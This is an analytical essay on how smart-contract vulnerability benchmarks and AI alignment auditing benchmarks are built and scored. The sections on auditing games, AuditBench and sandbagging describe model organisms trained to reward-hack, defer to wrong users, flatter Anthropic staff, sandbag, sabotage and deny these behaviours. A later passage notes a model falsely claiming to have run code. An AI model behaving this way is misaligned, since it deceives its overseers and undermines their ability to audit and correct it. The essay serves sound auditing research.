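Slither makes errors in four of the 16 groups of test contracts, and some of these errors come from differences in how reentrancy is defined. One of the four groups covers `delegatecall`, a command that runs another contract's code on the caller's stored data. The researchers label all four contracts in that group reentrant by definition, but some tools do not treat the command as malicious. Another group covers read-only reentrancy, in which a second contract reads data that the first has only half updated. Tools often classify calls that only read data as harmless.

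Mythril's rise is partly due to the higher base rate in the test set. About 28% of the real contracts are reentrant, compared with half of the test contracts, and F1 tends to be higher when flaws are common. A program that flagged every test contract would have an F1 of 0.67, the same as Mythril's, but its accuracy would be 50%, compared with Mythril's 67%. Only Slither and Aderyn have a higher F1.

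The published precision and recall imply that Slither's false-positive rate was about 5% on real contracts and about 34% on the test contracts, while Mythril's was about 4% and 33%. With the test-contract error rates and a base rate of 28%, Slither would have an F1 of about 0.61 and Mythril about 0.53. Both tools therefore did worse on the test contracts, and Mythril's apparent improvement disappears.

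The tools' exact ranking on the test set is also uncertain. With 143 contracts, an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about seven or eight points. Many of the contracts are also variants of one another, so a single weakness in a tool can lower its accuracy by several points.

Yashavant and colleagues also tested tools on real and handwritten code. Slither had the highest F1 on their real functions, but Sailfish scored highest on 239 handwritten ones, which include unusual cases that its method handles well. In the 2026 study, Sailfish could not analyse any of the test contracts. A tool's success on handwritten cases evidently depends on who wrote them and in which version of the language.

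Small test contracts make it easier to find out why a tool fails, but they are a poor guide to how often it will fail in practice. *Reentrancy Redux*, the analysis behind the University of British Columbia's collection of real attacks, found that these attacks frequently involve complex interactions across several contracts, projects or even blockchains. Only six of the test contracts concern reentrancy across contracts.

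### Runs that crashed

The researchers at first discarded every run that ended with an error code. This drastically lowered the tools' scores, so they changed the rule to count a run as failed only if it ended with an error code and had reported no vulnerability.

For example, a hypothetical tool runs on 100 contracts, 30 of them reentrant, and finishes on 60. Among those 60, it correctly flags 12 of the 20 reentrant contracts and wrongly flags 4 of the 40 safe ones. It crashes on the other 40 contracts. In 12 of those runs it reported reentrancy before crashing, correctly in six, and in the remaining 28 it reported nothing.

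| Treatment of the crashed runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them all out | 12/16 = 0.75 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| Count them all as "not flagged" | 12/16 = 0.75 | 12/30 = 0.40 |
| Keep those with a report, leave out the rest | 18/28 = 0.64 | 18/26 = 0.69 |
| Keep those with a report, count the rest as "not flagged" | 18/28 = 0.64 | 18/30 = 0.60 |

The third row uses the researchers' rule. Precision changes only when reports from crashed runs count. It falls in that case, but would have risen if more than three-quarters of those reports had been correct. Recall changes in almost every row because the treatment determines which reentrant contracts are included in the calculation.

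Securify has a precision of 1.00 on the real contracts. The researchers attribute this to its failures on many reentrant contracts, but that can't be right, because a reentrant contract cannot produce a false alarm. Leaving out reentrant contracts can inflate recall, but inflating precision would require leaving out safe contracts that the tool would have flagged. The researchers also describe the score as a test-set result, although their table shows that Securify never ran on the test set.

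The scores seem to leave out failed runs, which would have raised Securify's recall. Its published accuracy fits its precision and recall only if about 23% of the contracts it analysed were reentrant, compared with 28% of the whole set, which suggests that it failed more often on reentrant contracts. If those failures counted as missed flaws, its recall would fall from 0.48 to about 0.30. Vandal's would fall further, from 0.52 to about 0.2, because it analysed fewer than a third of the contracts.

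### Agreement among the analysers

None of the tools reported reentrancy in 252 of the real contracts. The other 180 or so were each flagged by at least one tool, but at most 122 of them are reentrant. So about 60 or more safe contracts drew a false alarm.

The paper gives two different figures for the number of reentrant contracts, out of 122, that at least six tools flagged. The results section reports 78 (64%), but the conclusion reports 38 (31%), which the researchers cite as evidence that even a bare majority of tools seldom agrees. The published recalls imply that an average of roughly five tools flagged each reentrant contract, which is compatible with either figure.

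If the correct number is 78, a majority of the tools agreed on most of the reentrant contracts, and this evidence gives weaker support to the researchers' description of the field as "fractured and unreliable". Failed runs also lower agreement, as they did in Sendner and colleagues' comparison.

### Labels that language models helped to correct

After labelling the contracts by hand, the researchers gave them to four OpenAI language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and o4-mini. When a model's answer differed from a label, three of the researchers read its explanation and examined the contract again. They judged most of these differences to be the model's mistakes, but the explanations helped them find nine wrong labels among the real contracts. They then scored the same four models against the corrected labels.

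The table gives accuracy for these models, for Slither, and for gpt-oss, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download. All the models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

| Detector | Helped to check the labels | Accuracy, real contracts | Accuracy, test contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Yes | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Slither | Three errors in the test set | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 0.94 | 0.82 |
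| gpt-oss | No | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.85 | 0.53 |

The paper emphasises F1 on the real contracts, where o3-mini scores 0.96 and Slither 0.92. However, o3-mini's score appears to be a weighted F1, averaged across both classes, while Slither's is an ordinary F1. The recall reported for o3-mini equals its accuracy, as weighted recall always does, and its precision and recall cannot both be ordinary measures if its accuracy is 0.96. Slither's weighted F1 would be about 0.95, and o3-mini's ordinary F1 would be about 0.93, so the real gap is about one percentage point, or four contracts.

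Nine corrected labels could therefore determine which detector ranks first. The paper does not report o3-mini's score on the original labels. If all nine corrections raised its accuracy, it would have scored about 0.94 without them.

Label errors that nobody corrected may matter too. Suppose 20 labels are wrong and a model makes the same mistake on eight of those contracts. The reviewers check the 12 disagreements and correct those labels, but they have no reason to check the other eight. The model then scores as correct on all 20 contracts, although it was right about only 12. With four models, an error escapes this check only if all four repeat it, which is more likely when one company made them all.

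The researchers acknowledge that such an effect may partly explain o3-mini's high score. They also mention anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion already seen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured anchoring with 410 paid annotators who assigned themes to quotations from community discussions. GPT-4's average F1 against the annotators' majority labels was 0.47 when they labelled on their own, and 0.79 when other annotators labelled the same quotations after seeing GPT-4's suggestions. A model from Meta gained about as much when annotators saw its suggestions.

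That experiment probably overstates the danger for contracts. Its annotators were non-specialists doing a subjective task, and they saw the suggestions before making up their minds, whereas the contract researchers labelled first and consulted the models later. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of people and language models labelling text together, uses the same order to keep the first human judgment independent. Labelling first reduces anchoring in the first round but does not help with errors that the labels and the models share.

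Circularity is much stronger when a model supplies all the labels. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) reports on search systems that used a language model to order their results. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, 12 systems scored above 0.95 against that model's own judgments but between 0.68 and 0.72 against human judgments. In the contract study, people made the final decision on every label, so any inflation of the scores should be far smaller.

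The other models' results also suggest that circularity is only part of the explanation. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped check the labels too, yet both finished well behind Slither. The model gpt-oss did not help check them, yet it matched o4-mini on the real contracts and beat every other detector on the test contracts. But it comes from the same company as the other models, so it might share some of their tendencies.

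All the language models had a different advantage over the analysers. Their prompt contained an informal version of the researchers' labelling procedure, including its definitions of outside calls, changes to stored data and locks, while Slither used its own rule. Being able to supply a definition in the prompt is useful to developers who can write one, but it means the comparison partly measures which tools received the researchers' definition, not only which are better at finding reentrancy.

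The researchers respond to doubts about their labels by noting that the tools disagree with one another even on clear cases. They think the inconsistencies come mainly from the tools' rules and would remain if some labels were wrong. This is a good defence of the finding that analysers are inconsistent, because measuring agreement requires no labels. It does not defend the claim that o3-mini is better than Slither, which depends on a handful of labels.

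The same group has since reported another result in favour of language models. In *Advanced Large Language Models Prompting Strategies for Reentrancy Classification and Explanation*, Rizzo, Spanò and colleagues (2026) found that a reasoning model given structural evidence about the code outperformed static analysis on manually verified contracts. A more independent test would use contracts labelled by people who had never seen output from any of the detectors being compared.

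## Tests with planted bugs and planted model behaviours

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes over labels by planting the flaws themselves, because they then know what each flaw is and where it is. Ghaleb and Pattabiraman (2020), in *How Effective are Smart Contract Analysis Tools?*, planted 9,369 bugs of seven types in 50 Ethereum contracts and ran six static analysers on the altered contracts. AI researchers do something similar when they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and test whether an auditor can find it.

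Planting makes recall easy to measure, but a tool may be better or worse at finding planted flaws than natural ones.

### How SolidiFI plants bugs

The 50 contracts have between 39 and 741 lines each and include tokens, wallets and games. A program called SolidiFI marks every place in a contract where a bug of a given type would fit without stopping the code from compiling, and plants one in each. It handles each type separately, which produces seven faulty versions of every contract, and it logs the location of each bug. It has three methods:

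- inserting a ready-made piece of faulty code, such as a whole function;
- rewriting sound code, for example by replacing a 256-bit number with an 8-bit one, which overflows much sooner;
- removing a protection, such as the command that cancels a transaction when a payment fails.

SolidiFI uses rewriting only for overflow and for misuse of `tx.origin` (checking who started a chain of calls instead of who made the latest one). It removes protections only to create unhandled payment failures. All the reentrancy bugs are inserted code, like this one, with comments added:

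```solidity
function withdraw_balances_re_ent36() public {
    // send the caller their whole balance
    if (msg.sender.send(balances[msg.sender]))
        // record the payment only afterwards
        balances[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

The contract around this function manages tokens and never calls the function. The payment uses `send`, but Ghaleb and Pattabiraman still count such code as reentrant, because a change in the price of computation could make an attack possible. It would be safe under the single definition from the 2026 retest. When a bug is planted, people know where the suspicious code is but can still disagree about whether it is a flaw.

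### What the six analysers missed

The researchers tested each tool only on the types of bug it is supposed to detect, with a limit of 15 minutes per contract and bug type. A detection counted only if the tool reported the right type of bug on the right line. In the last column below, any report on the right line counts, even if it names the wrong type of bug. The figures in all columns are calculated from the published counts.

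| Tool | Bug types tested | Planted bugs | Found, right line and type | Found, right line only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slither | 4 | 5,434 | 82% | 98% |
| Securify | 4 | 5,319 | 69% | 72% |
| Mythril | 6 | 8,033 | 43% | 48% |
| Oyente | 5 | 6,767 | 18% | 30% |
| SmartCheck | 5 | 6,767 | 13% | 44% |
| Manticore | 2 | 2,676 | 9% | 16% |

SmartCheck ranks below Oyente under the strict rule and above it under the lenient one. SmartCheck identified none of the 1,343 reentrancy bugs as reentrancy, but it reported some problem on the right line for 1,237 of them.

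Mythril found a larger share of the planted bugs it was tested on than Oyente, SmartCheck or Manticore did. The paper describes it as the tool with the most undetected bugs, but it was also tested on more planted bugs than any other tool. Some bugs were missed because a tool crashed or could not analyse a file. Manticore crashed on 83 of the 123 contracts in the reentrancy test (one file can hold several contracts), and four files that Securify could not analyse account for 127 of its 232 missed reentrancy bugs.

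Reentrancy is the only type that all six tools cover, and three of those tools also appear in Abdelaziz and colleagues' test on real contracts. Slither found 100% of the planted cases and 99% of the real ones, and Mythril found 19% and 20%. But Oyente found 25% of the planted cases and 97% of the real ones. Different definitions of reentrancy probably explain part of that gap, because Oyente looks only for reentrancy through `call`, while SolidiFI also plants cases with `send`. However, Oyente also missed some planted cases that use `call`.

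### How the study judged false alarms

The tools also reported bugs where SolidiFI had planted none. These reports could have been right, because the original contracts might have had bugs of their own. Ghaleb and Pattabiraman had too many reports to check by hand, so they treated a report as correct if enough tools agreed on it (four of the six for reentrancy). They inspected up to 20 of the remaining reports for each tool and bug type, and used the share that were false to estimate the total number of false reports.

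Agreement between tools is a poor substitute for a label, as the hand check of the SmartBugs sample showed. Ghaleb and Pattabiraman acknowledge that their rule may undercount false alarms, and write that a random sample of the reports it excluded contained many false alarms.

Slither made 79 reentrancy reports outside the planted code, and the researchers estimate that 71 were false, so about 10% of its reports on the contracts' own code were correct. Counting the 1,343 planted bugs as well would raise its precision to 95%. But SolidiFI planted an average of 27 reentrancy bugs in each contract, so that figure would be almost useless for judging Slither's precision on ordinary code. Oyente had the most estimated false alarms for any one type of bug, with 801 for overflow, including one on a line that only stores a token's symbol. Slither also made 1,807 reports of other types, and SmartCheck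 made 1,520, but the researchers did not assess either set.

### The objection that planted bugs are isolated

Salzano and colleagues left SolidiFI out of their collection, although it met all four of their criteria for choosing sources. They argue that its planted bugs are isolated from the original contract and may not reflect real ones. The function above fits this description, since a tool can find the bug by reading four lines. The attacks that tools missed in Zheng and colleagues' study depended instead on how tokens, loans and several functions interact.

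The objection applies less to rewriting and removing protections, since these methods change code that the contract already uses. It also matters less when a tool fails, because a tool that misses a simple bug its developers say it detects has a gap, however artificial the test. Finding the same bug is weaker evidence that the tool would find a subtle one.

Missing a planted bug can be weak evidence against a detector if the code is strange enough. In one planted payment check, SolidiFI added a condition that is always true (`1==1`), so the transaction is cancelled whether or not the payment succeeds. Few developers would write such a line, and Mythril missed the bug because it examined only the part about the payment.

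Another advantage of planting flaws systematically is that the resulting sets are more varied than deployed contracts, as Di Angelo and Salzer note. They also rated SolidiFI's labels as consistent, but could not check them against another team's judgments because none of the labels overlap with those in the other 12 collections they merged.

The figure of 9,369 bugs probably overstates their variety. Ghaleb and Pattabiraman count two bugs as distinct if a tool would reason about them differently, but many are variants of the same prepared snippets inserted in different places. A tool that cannot recognise a snippet will probably miss most of its copies, so there are likely to be far fewer independent tests than bugs.

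Abdelaziz and colleagues object that sets like this contain only vulnerable examples, so they can't give realistic estimates of error rates. SolidiFI could partly meet this objection, because every faulty contract has an original version without the planted bug. A scorer could credit a tool only if it flags the planted line and does not flag the original code, much like the discrimination measure that Delaitre and colleagues describe. The original versions would still need checking for natural flaws.

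### Auditing games and AuditBench

A model organism is an AI model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a flaw. In an auditing game, one team trains such a model and another tries to identify the flaw without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. The model had learned reward hacking, or exploiting errors in the scoring used to train it. People cannot replay such a game once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 Anthropic project, a red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 35% to 93%.

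AuditBench is larger, with 56 models and 14 behaviours. One behaviour is deferring to users even when they are wrong. Another is giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and each behaviour appears in four of them. Two learned it from transcripts of conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, and two from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit the behaviour when asked, using a weaker method for one model in each pair and a stronger method for the other.

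The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. At the end of each audit it named ten possible behaviours, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted one. The agent ran 896 audits in each configuration, 16 per target model.

| Tool available besides chat | Runs that identified the planted behaviour |
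|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any one of these three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues plain text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes what a user might say, and in prefilling, it continues a reply that the auditor has started. The helper is a second model that writes up to 100 varied inputs at once. The remaining four tools inspect or alter the target's internal activity.

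The low scores without a helper are partly due to the agent, which never used the tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered only text completion. The benchmark therefore measures each tool together with a particular agent, and the tools might rank differently with a more capable auditor.

Averages also hide differences between behaviours, as they did for contract analysers. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for sabotage, and few of the 14 behaviours resemble sabotage.

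Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the models, covering six behaviours. The reported results seem to include these models, because animal welfare, one of the six behaviours, has 64 runs, which amounts to 16 on each of its four models. Including them may favour the tools that needed the most tuning.

### How training changed the rankings

How a behaviour was trained into a model affected the success rate more than most of the tools did. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% for models trained on transcripts and given the stronger training.

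The ranking of the tools also changed. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on transcript-trained models. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Tools that use the target's internal activity varied in a similar way. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker method against confessions. With the stronger method, they did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained ones. Testing only on the easiest group would have favoured tools that lowered the agent's success on the hardest.

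Other researchers have found the same sensitivity. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares different ways of training the same behaviour into a model. In most cases, interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, did substantially better on the easiest version than on the hardest. No training method made models consistently easier or harder to interpret across behaviours, tools and architectures, although one often made them harder.

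A possible explanation is that some training methods produce a stronger behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tests this by keeping the rate of the behaviour fixed. Other properties of the models, such as their general ability, still varied with the training method, and these properties correlated with how well the tools recovered the behaviour. A tool can therefore score very differently on two models that show the same behaviour equally often.

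### Wrong guesses and clean models

AuditBench's success rate is a form of recall. The agent can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, and every model in the test has a planted behaviour, so the score does not penalise false alarms. Abdelaziz and colleagues criticise contract benchmarks for the same limitation.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) has stricter rules. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, and the auditors had to work out which models were doing so. To win, they had to assign a probability of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every benign one, so an auditor who accused every model would lose. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

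Anthropic also included benign models when it tested a light version of its own pre-release audit. A human auditor and an AI agent examined three models trained to sabotage work and two benign ones, without knowing which were which. Two benign models can show whether an auditor flags every model, but they are too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

### Whether the plant took effect

If a planted flaw doesn't work, a tool that correctly ignores it appears to have missed something. Ghaleb and Pattabiraman checked whether missed bugs worked by sampling five from each of six types, and they triggered all 30 on a test version of Ethereum. They left out transaction-order bugs because an attacker would have to control the order of transactions in a block.

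Triggering a bug is easier than profiting from it. In the paper's example, a calculation returns 246 instead of −10, which proves that the overflow happens, but nobody loses money. The sample therefore shows that the planted code misbehaves, but not that every bug would meet a definition that requires theft.

With a planted model behaviour, testers need to know how often it appears. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 scenarios for each model, meant to bring out its planted behaviour, and had a language model score the responses. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. However, a behaviour can pass this test even if it is faint.

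Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied a stricter test to AuditBench's smaller models, which use Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Only seven of the 13 models they screened showed the planted behaviour clearly enough compared with the original Qwen. The other six may have failed to learn it, or the original model may already have shown something similar. In either case, an auditor could reasonably find nothing unusual.

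### Other flaws in the target

A tool can also find a real flaw that nobody planted. SolidiFI limits this problem by logging the line of each planted bug, so a report elsewhere does not affect recall and a person can check it separately. Behaviours have no line numbers, so AuditBench's judge compares each guess with a description of the planted behaviour, and a correct guess about something else gets no credit. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove Llama's existing quirks.

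They also created a flaw by accident. When they scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours they had not planted, they found that some models continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from models with the stronger training against confessions. The cause was an error in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply.

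The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were errors by the judge. Before the correction, an auditor could have reported a real and frequent defect and received no credit. The scores seem to have changed only modestly. The agent with chat alone succeeded about 37% of the time in figures that Sheshadri and colleagues published in March 2026, apparently before the retraining, and 35.5% of the time afterwards.

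Later checks on three of the retrained models still found smaller side effects, such as invented facts and off-topic remarks. Models with planted behaviours may always have some such flaws, because the training that adds a behaviour can also damage other abilities.

### Marks left by planting

A tool can score well by detecting signs that a bug was planted, rather than the bug itself. These signs are easy to see in SolidiFI, where function names include `bug_reEntrancy` and `bug_txorigin`. A language model that reads the source code could use these names as answers, though an analyser that ignores names could not. Renaming the functions would remove the most obvious clue, but a machine-learning detector trained on part of the set could still learn to recognise the repeated snippets, or functions unrelated to the rest of the contract.

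The marks that training leaves in a model are harder to see but may be just as useful to a tool. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms. An agent could often work out the purpose of the extra training by comparing each model's internal activity with that of the model it came from, even on text that seemed unrelated to that purpose. The study concludes that these traces are artificially strong compared with those of ordinary training, which has many goals and more varied data. It recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the extra training to make the test more realistic.

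*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces a tool that relies on a similar property. It compares the trained model's weights with a reference model's and isolates the direction in which they changed most. This works on planted behaviours because the training that plants them concentrates its changes in that direction. A behaviour that developed gradually during a model's main training might not leave such a concentrated change, and the auditor might not have a clean earlier version to compare against.

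Some of AuditBench's most successful tools may also benefit from how the behaviours were planted. When the agent used user sampling on the model that favours Anthropic researchers, the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training conversations had. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and 14 of 16 on a transcript-trained one. Text completion did best on models trained on documents, which are themselves plain text. A natural behaviour would not come with documents describing it.

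### Tests on natural behaviours

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. One way to find out is to test the same tool on both, as Kane and colleagues did with a method that trains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour. They hypothesise that a model that already has the behaviour will need less training to show it openly than one that does not.

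The first tests used five pairs of models, each consisting of a model with a planted behaviour and a matching control without it. Ten existing prompting methods could not distinguish the planted models from their controls, but training 5% of the parameters separated all five pairs. The same training approach also separated the seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen.

A natural test used a newer Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. When 5% of the adjustable parameters were trained, the model showed this behaviour 64% as strongly as after unrestricted training. For two control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%.

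The labels in this natural test are less certain than planted ones. They come from an earlier automated search, which found prompts that led the model to invent code results but none that produced the two control behaviours. The model might still have either control behaviour in situations the search did not reach. Kane and colleagues also did not compare their method with other tools in a realistic audit, so its success on planted and natural behaviours does not yet show that it would help an auditor who has no particular behaviour in mind.

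## EVMbench: AI agents graded against known audit findings

Planted flaws may not resemble the ones that cost people money, so some benchmark designers use real attacks and the findings of professional audits instead. EVMbench, which OpenAI released in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec, grades AI agents against audit findings. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and work through a long task without help.

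### Attacks outside the tools' scope

Older analysers mostly look for flaws that rarely lead to large thefts. In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023) studied 127 attacks on decentralised finance (DeFi), which covers lending, trading and similar services run by smart contracts. The attacks caused $2.3 billion in losses. The researchers ran Slither, Mythril, Oyente, ConFuzzius and Solhint on the attacked contracts and compared the flaw behind each attack with the types each tool is meant to detect.

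None of the five tools had a rule for the flaws exploited in 95 of the 127 attacks (75%). These attacks caused 88% of the losses. The most common problem was a missing check or piece of logic, which led to 42 attacks. Another 29 attacks manipulated a price that the contract relied on. Four of the tools check for integer overflow and all five check for mishandled errors, but neither flaw caused any of the attacks.

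The tools detected the flaw in 11 attacks, all reentrancy. Slither found all 11 and Mythril found one. Those 11 are 85% of the 13 reentrancy attacks, 34% of the 32 attacks within the tools' scope, and 9% of all 127, so the detection rate depends heavily on which attacks are counted. The tools Zheng and colleagues used had missed all eight reentrancy attacks in their test, but Slither was not one of those tools.

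Abdelaziz and colleagues cite the 75% figure to explain why their ScBench omits price manipulation and flash-loan attacks. The tools would all score near zero on these attacks, so the results could not be used to compare the tools. But a ranking based only on textbook flaws has little bearing on most large attacks. Language-model agents are not limited to a fixed list of patterns, so a benchmark for them can include more kinds of flaws.

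### How EVMbench grades agents

EVMbench launched with 120 high-severity vulnerabilities from 40 audits. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), most come from open competitions on Code4rena, where independent auditors look for flaws in a project's code. Several others come from auditing Tempo, a payments blockchain. The agents work without internet access, so they cannot look up the published audit.

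The benchmark has three modes. The launch figures below are from Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*.

| Mode | What the agent does | How the result is graded | Vulnerabilities | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Audits the code and writes a report | A language model, GPT-5, checks the report for each listed flaw | 120 | 45.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Patch | Repairs the code | The project's own tests must still pass, and tests that exploit the flaw must fail | 45 | 41.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
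| Exploit | Takes money from contracts on a private test blockchain | A program replays the agent's transactions and checks the balances | 24 | 72.2% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |

The three percentages are not directly comparable because each mode uses a different set of flaws. The 24 flaws in Exploit mode are those the developers could turn into working test attacks, and they may be easier to find than the rest.

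OpenAI's announcement now gives 117 vulnerabilities and a top Exploit score of 71.0%, without explaining why the figures changed. Removing one of the 24 flaws, if the agent had fully exploited it, would produce the new score, since 72.2% is about 17.33 points out of 24, and 16.33 out of 23 is 71.0%.

### Reports that match nothing on the list

Detect mode measures only recall. The judge checks whether the agent's report contains each listed flaw, so other findings do not affect the score. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot reliably tell whether an additional finding is a flaw the auditors missed or a false alarm.

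Suppose two agents audit code with 10 listed flaws. Each finds 6, but agent A also files 5 reports that match none of the listed flaws, and agent B files 50.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws found | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Unlisted reports | 5 | 50 |
| Detect score | 60% | 60% |
| Precision if every unlisted report is wrong | 6/11 = 55% | 6/56 = 11% |
| Precision if every unlisted report is right | 100% | 100% |

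A developer would have to read 56 reports from B but only 11 from A to find the same six listed flaws. B may still be the better auditor. If 20 of B's unlisted reports are right and all of A's are wrong, B has found 26 real flaws to A's six, with a precision of 46% to A's 55%. Scoring against the list would give B the same result if all 50 of its unlisted reports were false alarms.

Unlisted reports can even match something the auditors found, because EVMbench includes only some of the known findings from each audit, as Nethermind, which sells an AI audit tool, points out in *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026). Another benchmark, SCABench, includes all the known findings, which allows a better estimate of precision, although auditors miss flaws too. Researchers can estimate how many flaws a list lacks, but that estimate doesn't show which unlisted reports are correct.

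Nethermind's tool initially filed 3,230 reports on EVMbench and found 74% of the 120 listed flaws. A validation step removed 2,432 reports, leaving 798, and lowered the share of flaws found to 67%, a loss of about nine flaws. Nethermind describes this as cutting false positives by 75%, but the benchmark cannot show how many of the removed reports correctly described unlisted flaws.

The list may also contain flaws that do not exist. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts and is developing its own AI tools, reviewed some of the newer entries and judged that four were impossible to exploit. In two of these, Solidity's built-in arithmetic check would cancel the supposed attack. If OpenZeppelin is right, an agent that correctly ignores all four loses 3.3 percentage points of recall. All four come from the Tempo material, so they are weak evidence about the quality of the contest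 findings that make up most of the list.

### The March 2026 re-evaluation

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated the Detect and Exploit tests with more agents. Two of the researchers work at Zhejiang University and the third at BlockSec, a contract security company. One of their main concerns was that the models might have seen the audits in training, because about 36 of the 40 code repositories were public before August 2025. The other was that the original test had run most models only on their makers' own scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its work.

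The researchers kept the original tasks and judge but made three changes:

- They tested 26 combinations of model, scaffold and settings in Detect mode and 15 in Exploit mode, compared with 14 in the original study.
- They ran three of the models on both the maker's scaffold and OpenCode, an open-source alternative.
- They added 22 real attacks that took place after mid-February 2026, when all the models had been released or were about to be.

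They left out Patch mode because they thought its difficulty mostly came from having to find the flaw. The table shows results for some of the agents, with ranks in brackets.

| Agent | Detect, EVMbench (of 26) | Exploit, EVMbench (of 15) | Detect, new incidents (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% (1st) | 58.3% (2nd) | 65.0% (1st) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | 37.5% (2nd) | 20.8% (14th) | 30.0% (8th) |
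| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% (6th) | 61.1% (1st) | 55.0% (3rd) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5% (21st) | 41.4% (7th) | 59.1% (2nd) |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% (25th) | – | 42.9% (7th) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% (26th) | 45.8% (4th) | – |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the rankings are unstable. Gemini 3 Pro came last at finding flaws but fourth at exploiting them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools fell from second place on EVMbench to last on the new incidents. Many agents also scored so closely that a few disputed labels could change their order. In Detect mode, four flaws separated sixth place from fourteenth, and OpenZeppelin rejects four of the labelled flaws.

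Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The researchers say that GLM-5 rose from 25th to 7th, but it was second from last both times. Claude Opus 4.6 led the original Detect test, the repeat and the new incidents. If the GPT-5.3-Codex agents used OpenAI's scaffold throughout, six of the eight agents tested on the incidents finished in the same order relative to one another as on EVMbench. The two exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and the high-effort version of GPT-5.3-Codex. (The paper's description of its methods lists a partly different set of eight agents from its results.)

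The Exploit scores changed much more between the two studies. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% in the original and at most 49.7% in the repeat, while GPT-5.2 fell from 62.5% to between 16.7% and 37.5%. Most agents in the repeat ran each task only once, and the researchers accessed the models through OpenRouter, a third-party service. They acknowledge that such services sometimes serve a different model from the one advertised, so the fall may not reflect the models' abilities.

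Chance could also explain some of the difference between scaffolds. In five of six comparisons, OpenCode found two to six more flaws out of 120 than the maker's scaffold. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same agent found 97, 95 and 100 of the listed flaws in three runs under identical conditions. OpenCode's five wins suggest a real advantage, but single runs cannot show how large it is.

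Peng and colleagues also checked the judge, GPT-5, with altered versions of the listed findings. It accepted all 120 that still described the right flaw. It wrongly accepted 3 of 120 that did not, and 4 of 120 incorrect ones that began by claiming to be correct. Two newer judges made one error on each of the incorrect sets. These tests are probably easier than real grading, because an agent's report may describe half of a flaw or mix it with dozens of other findings. Scores can be corrected for judge error, but only with error rates measured on realistic reports.

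### New incidents and the discovery bottleneck

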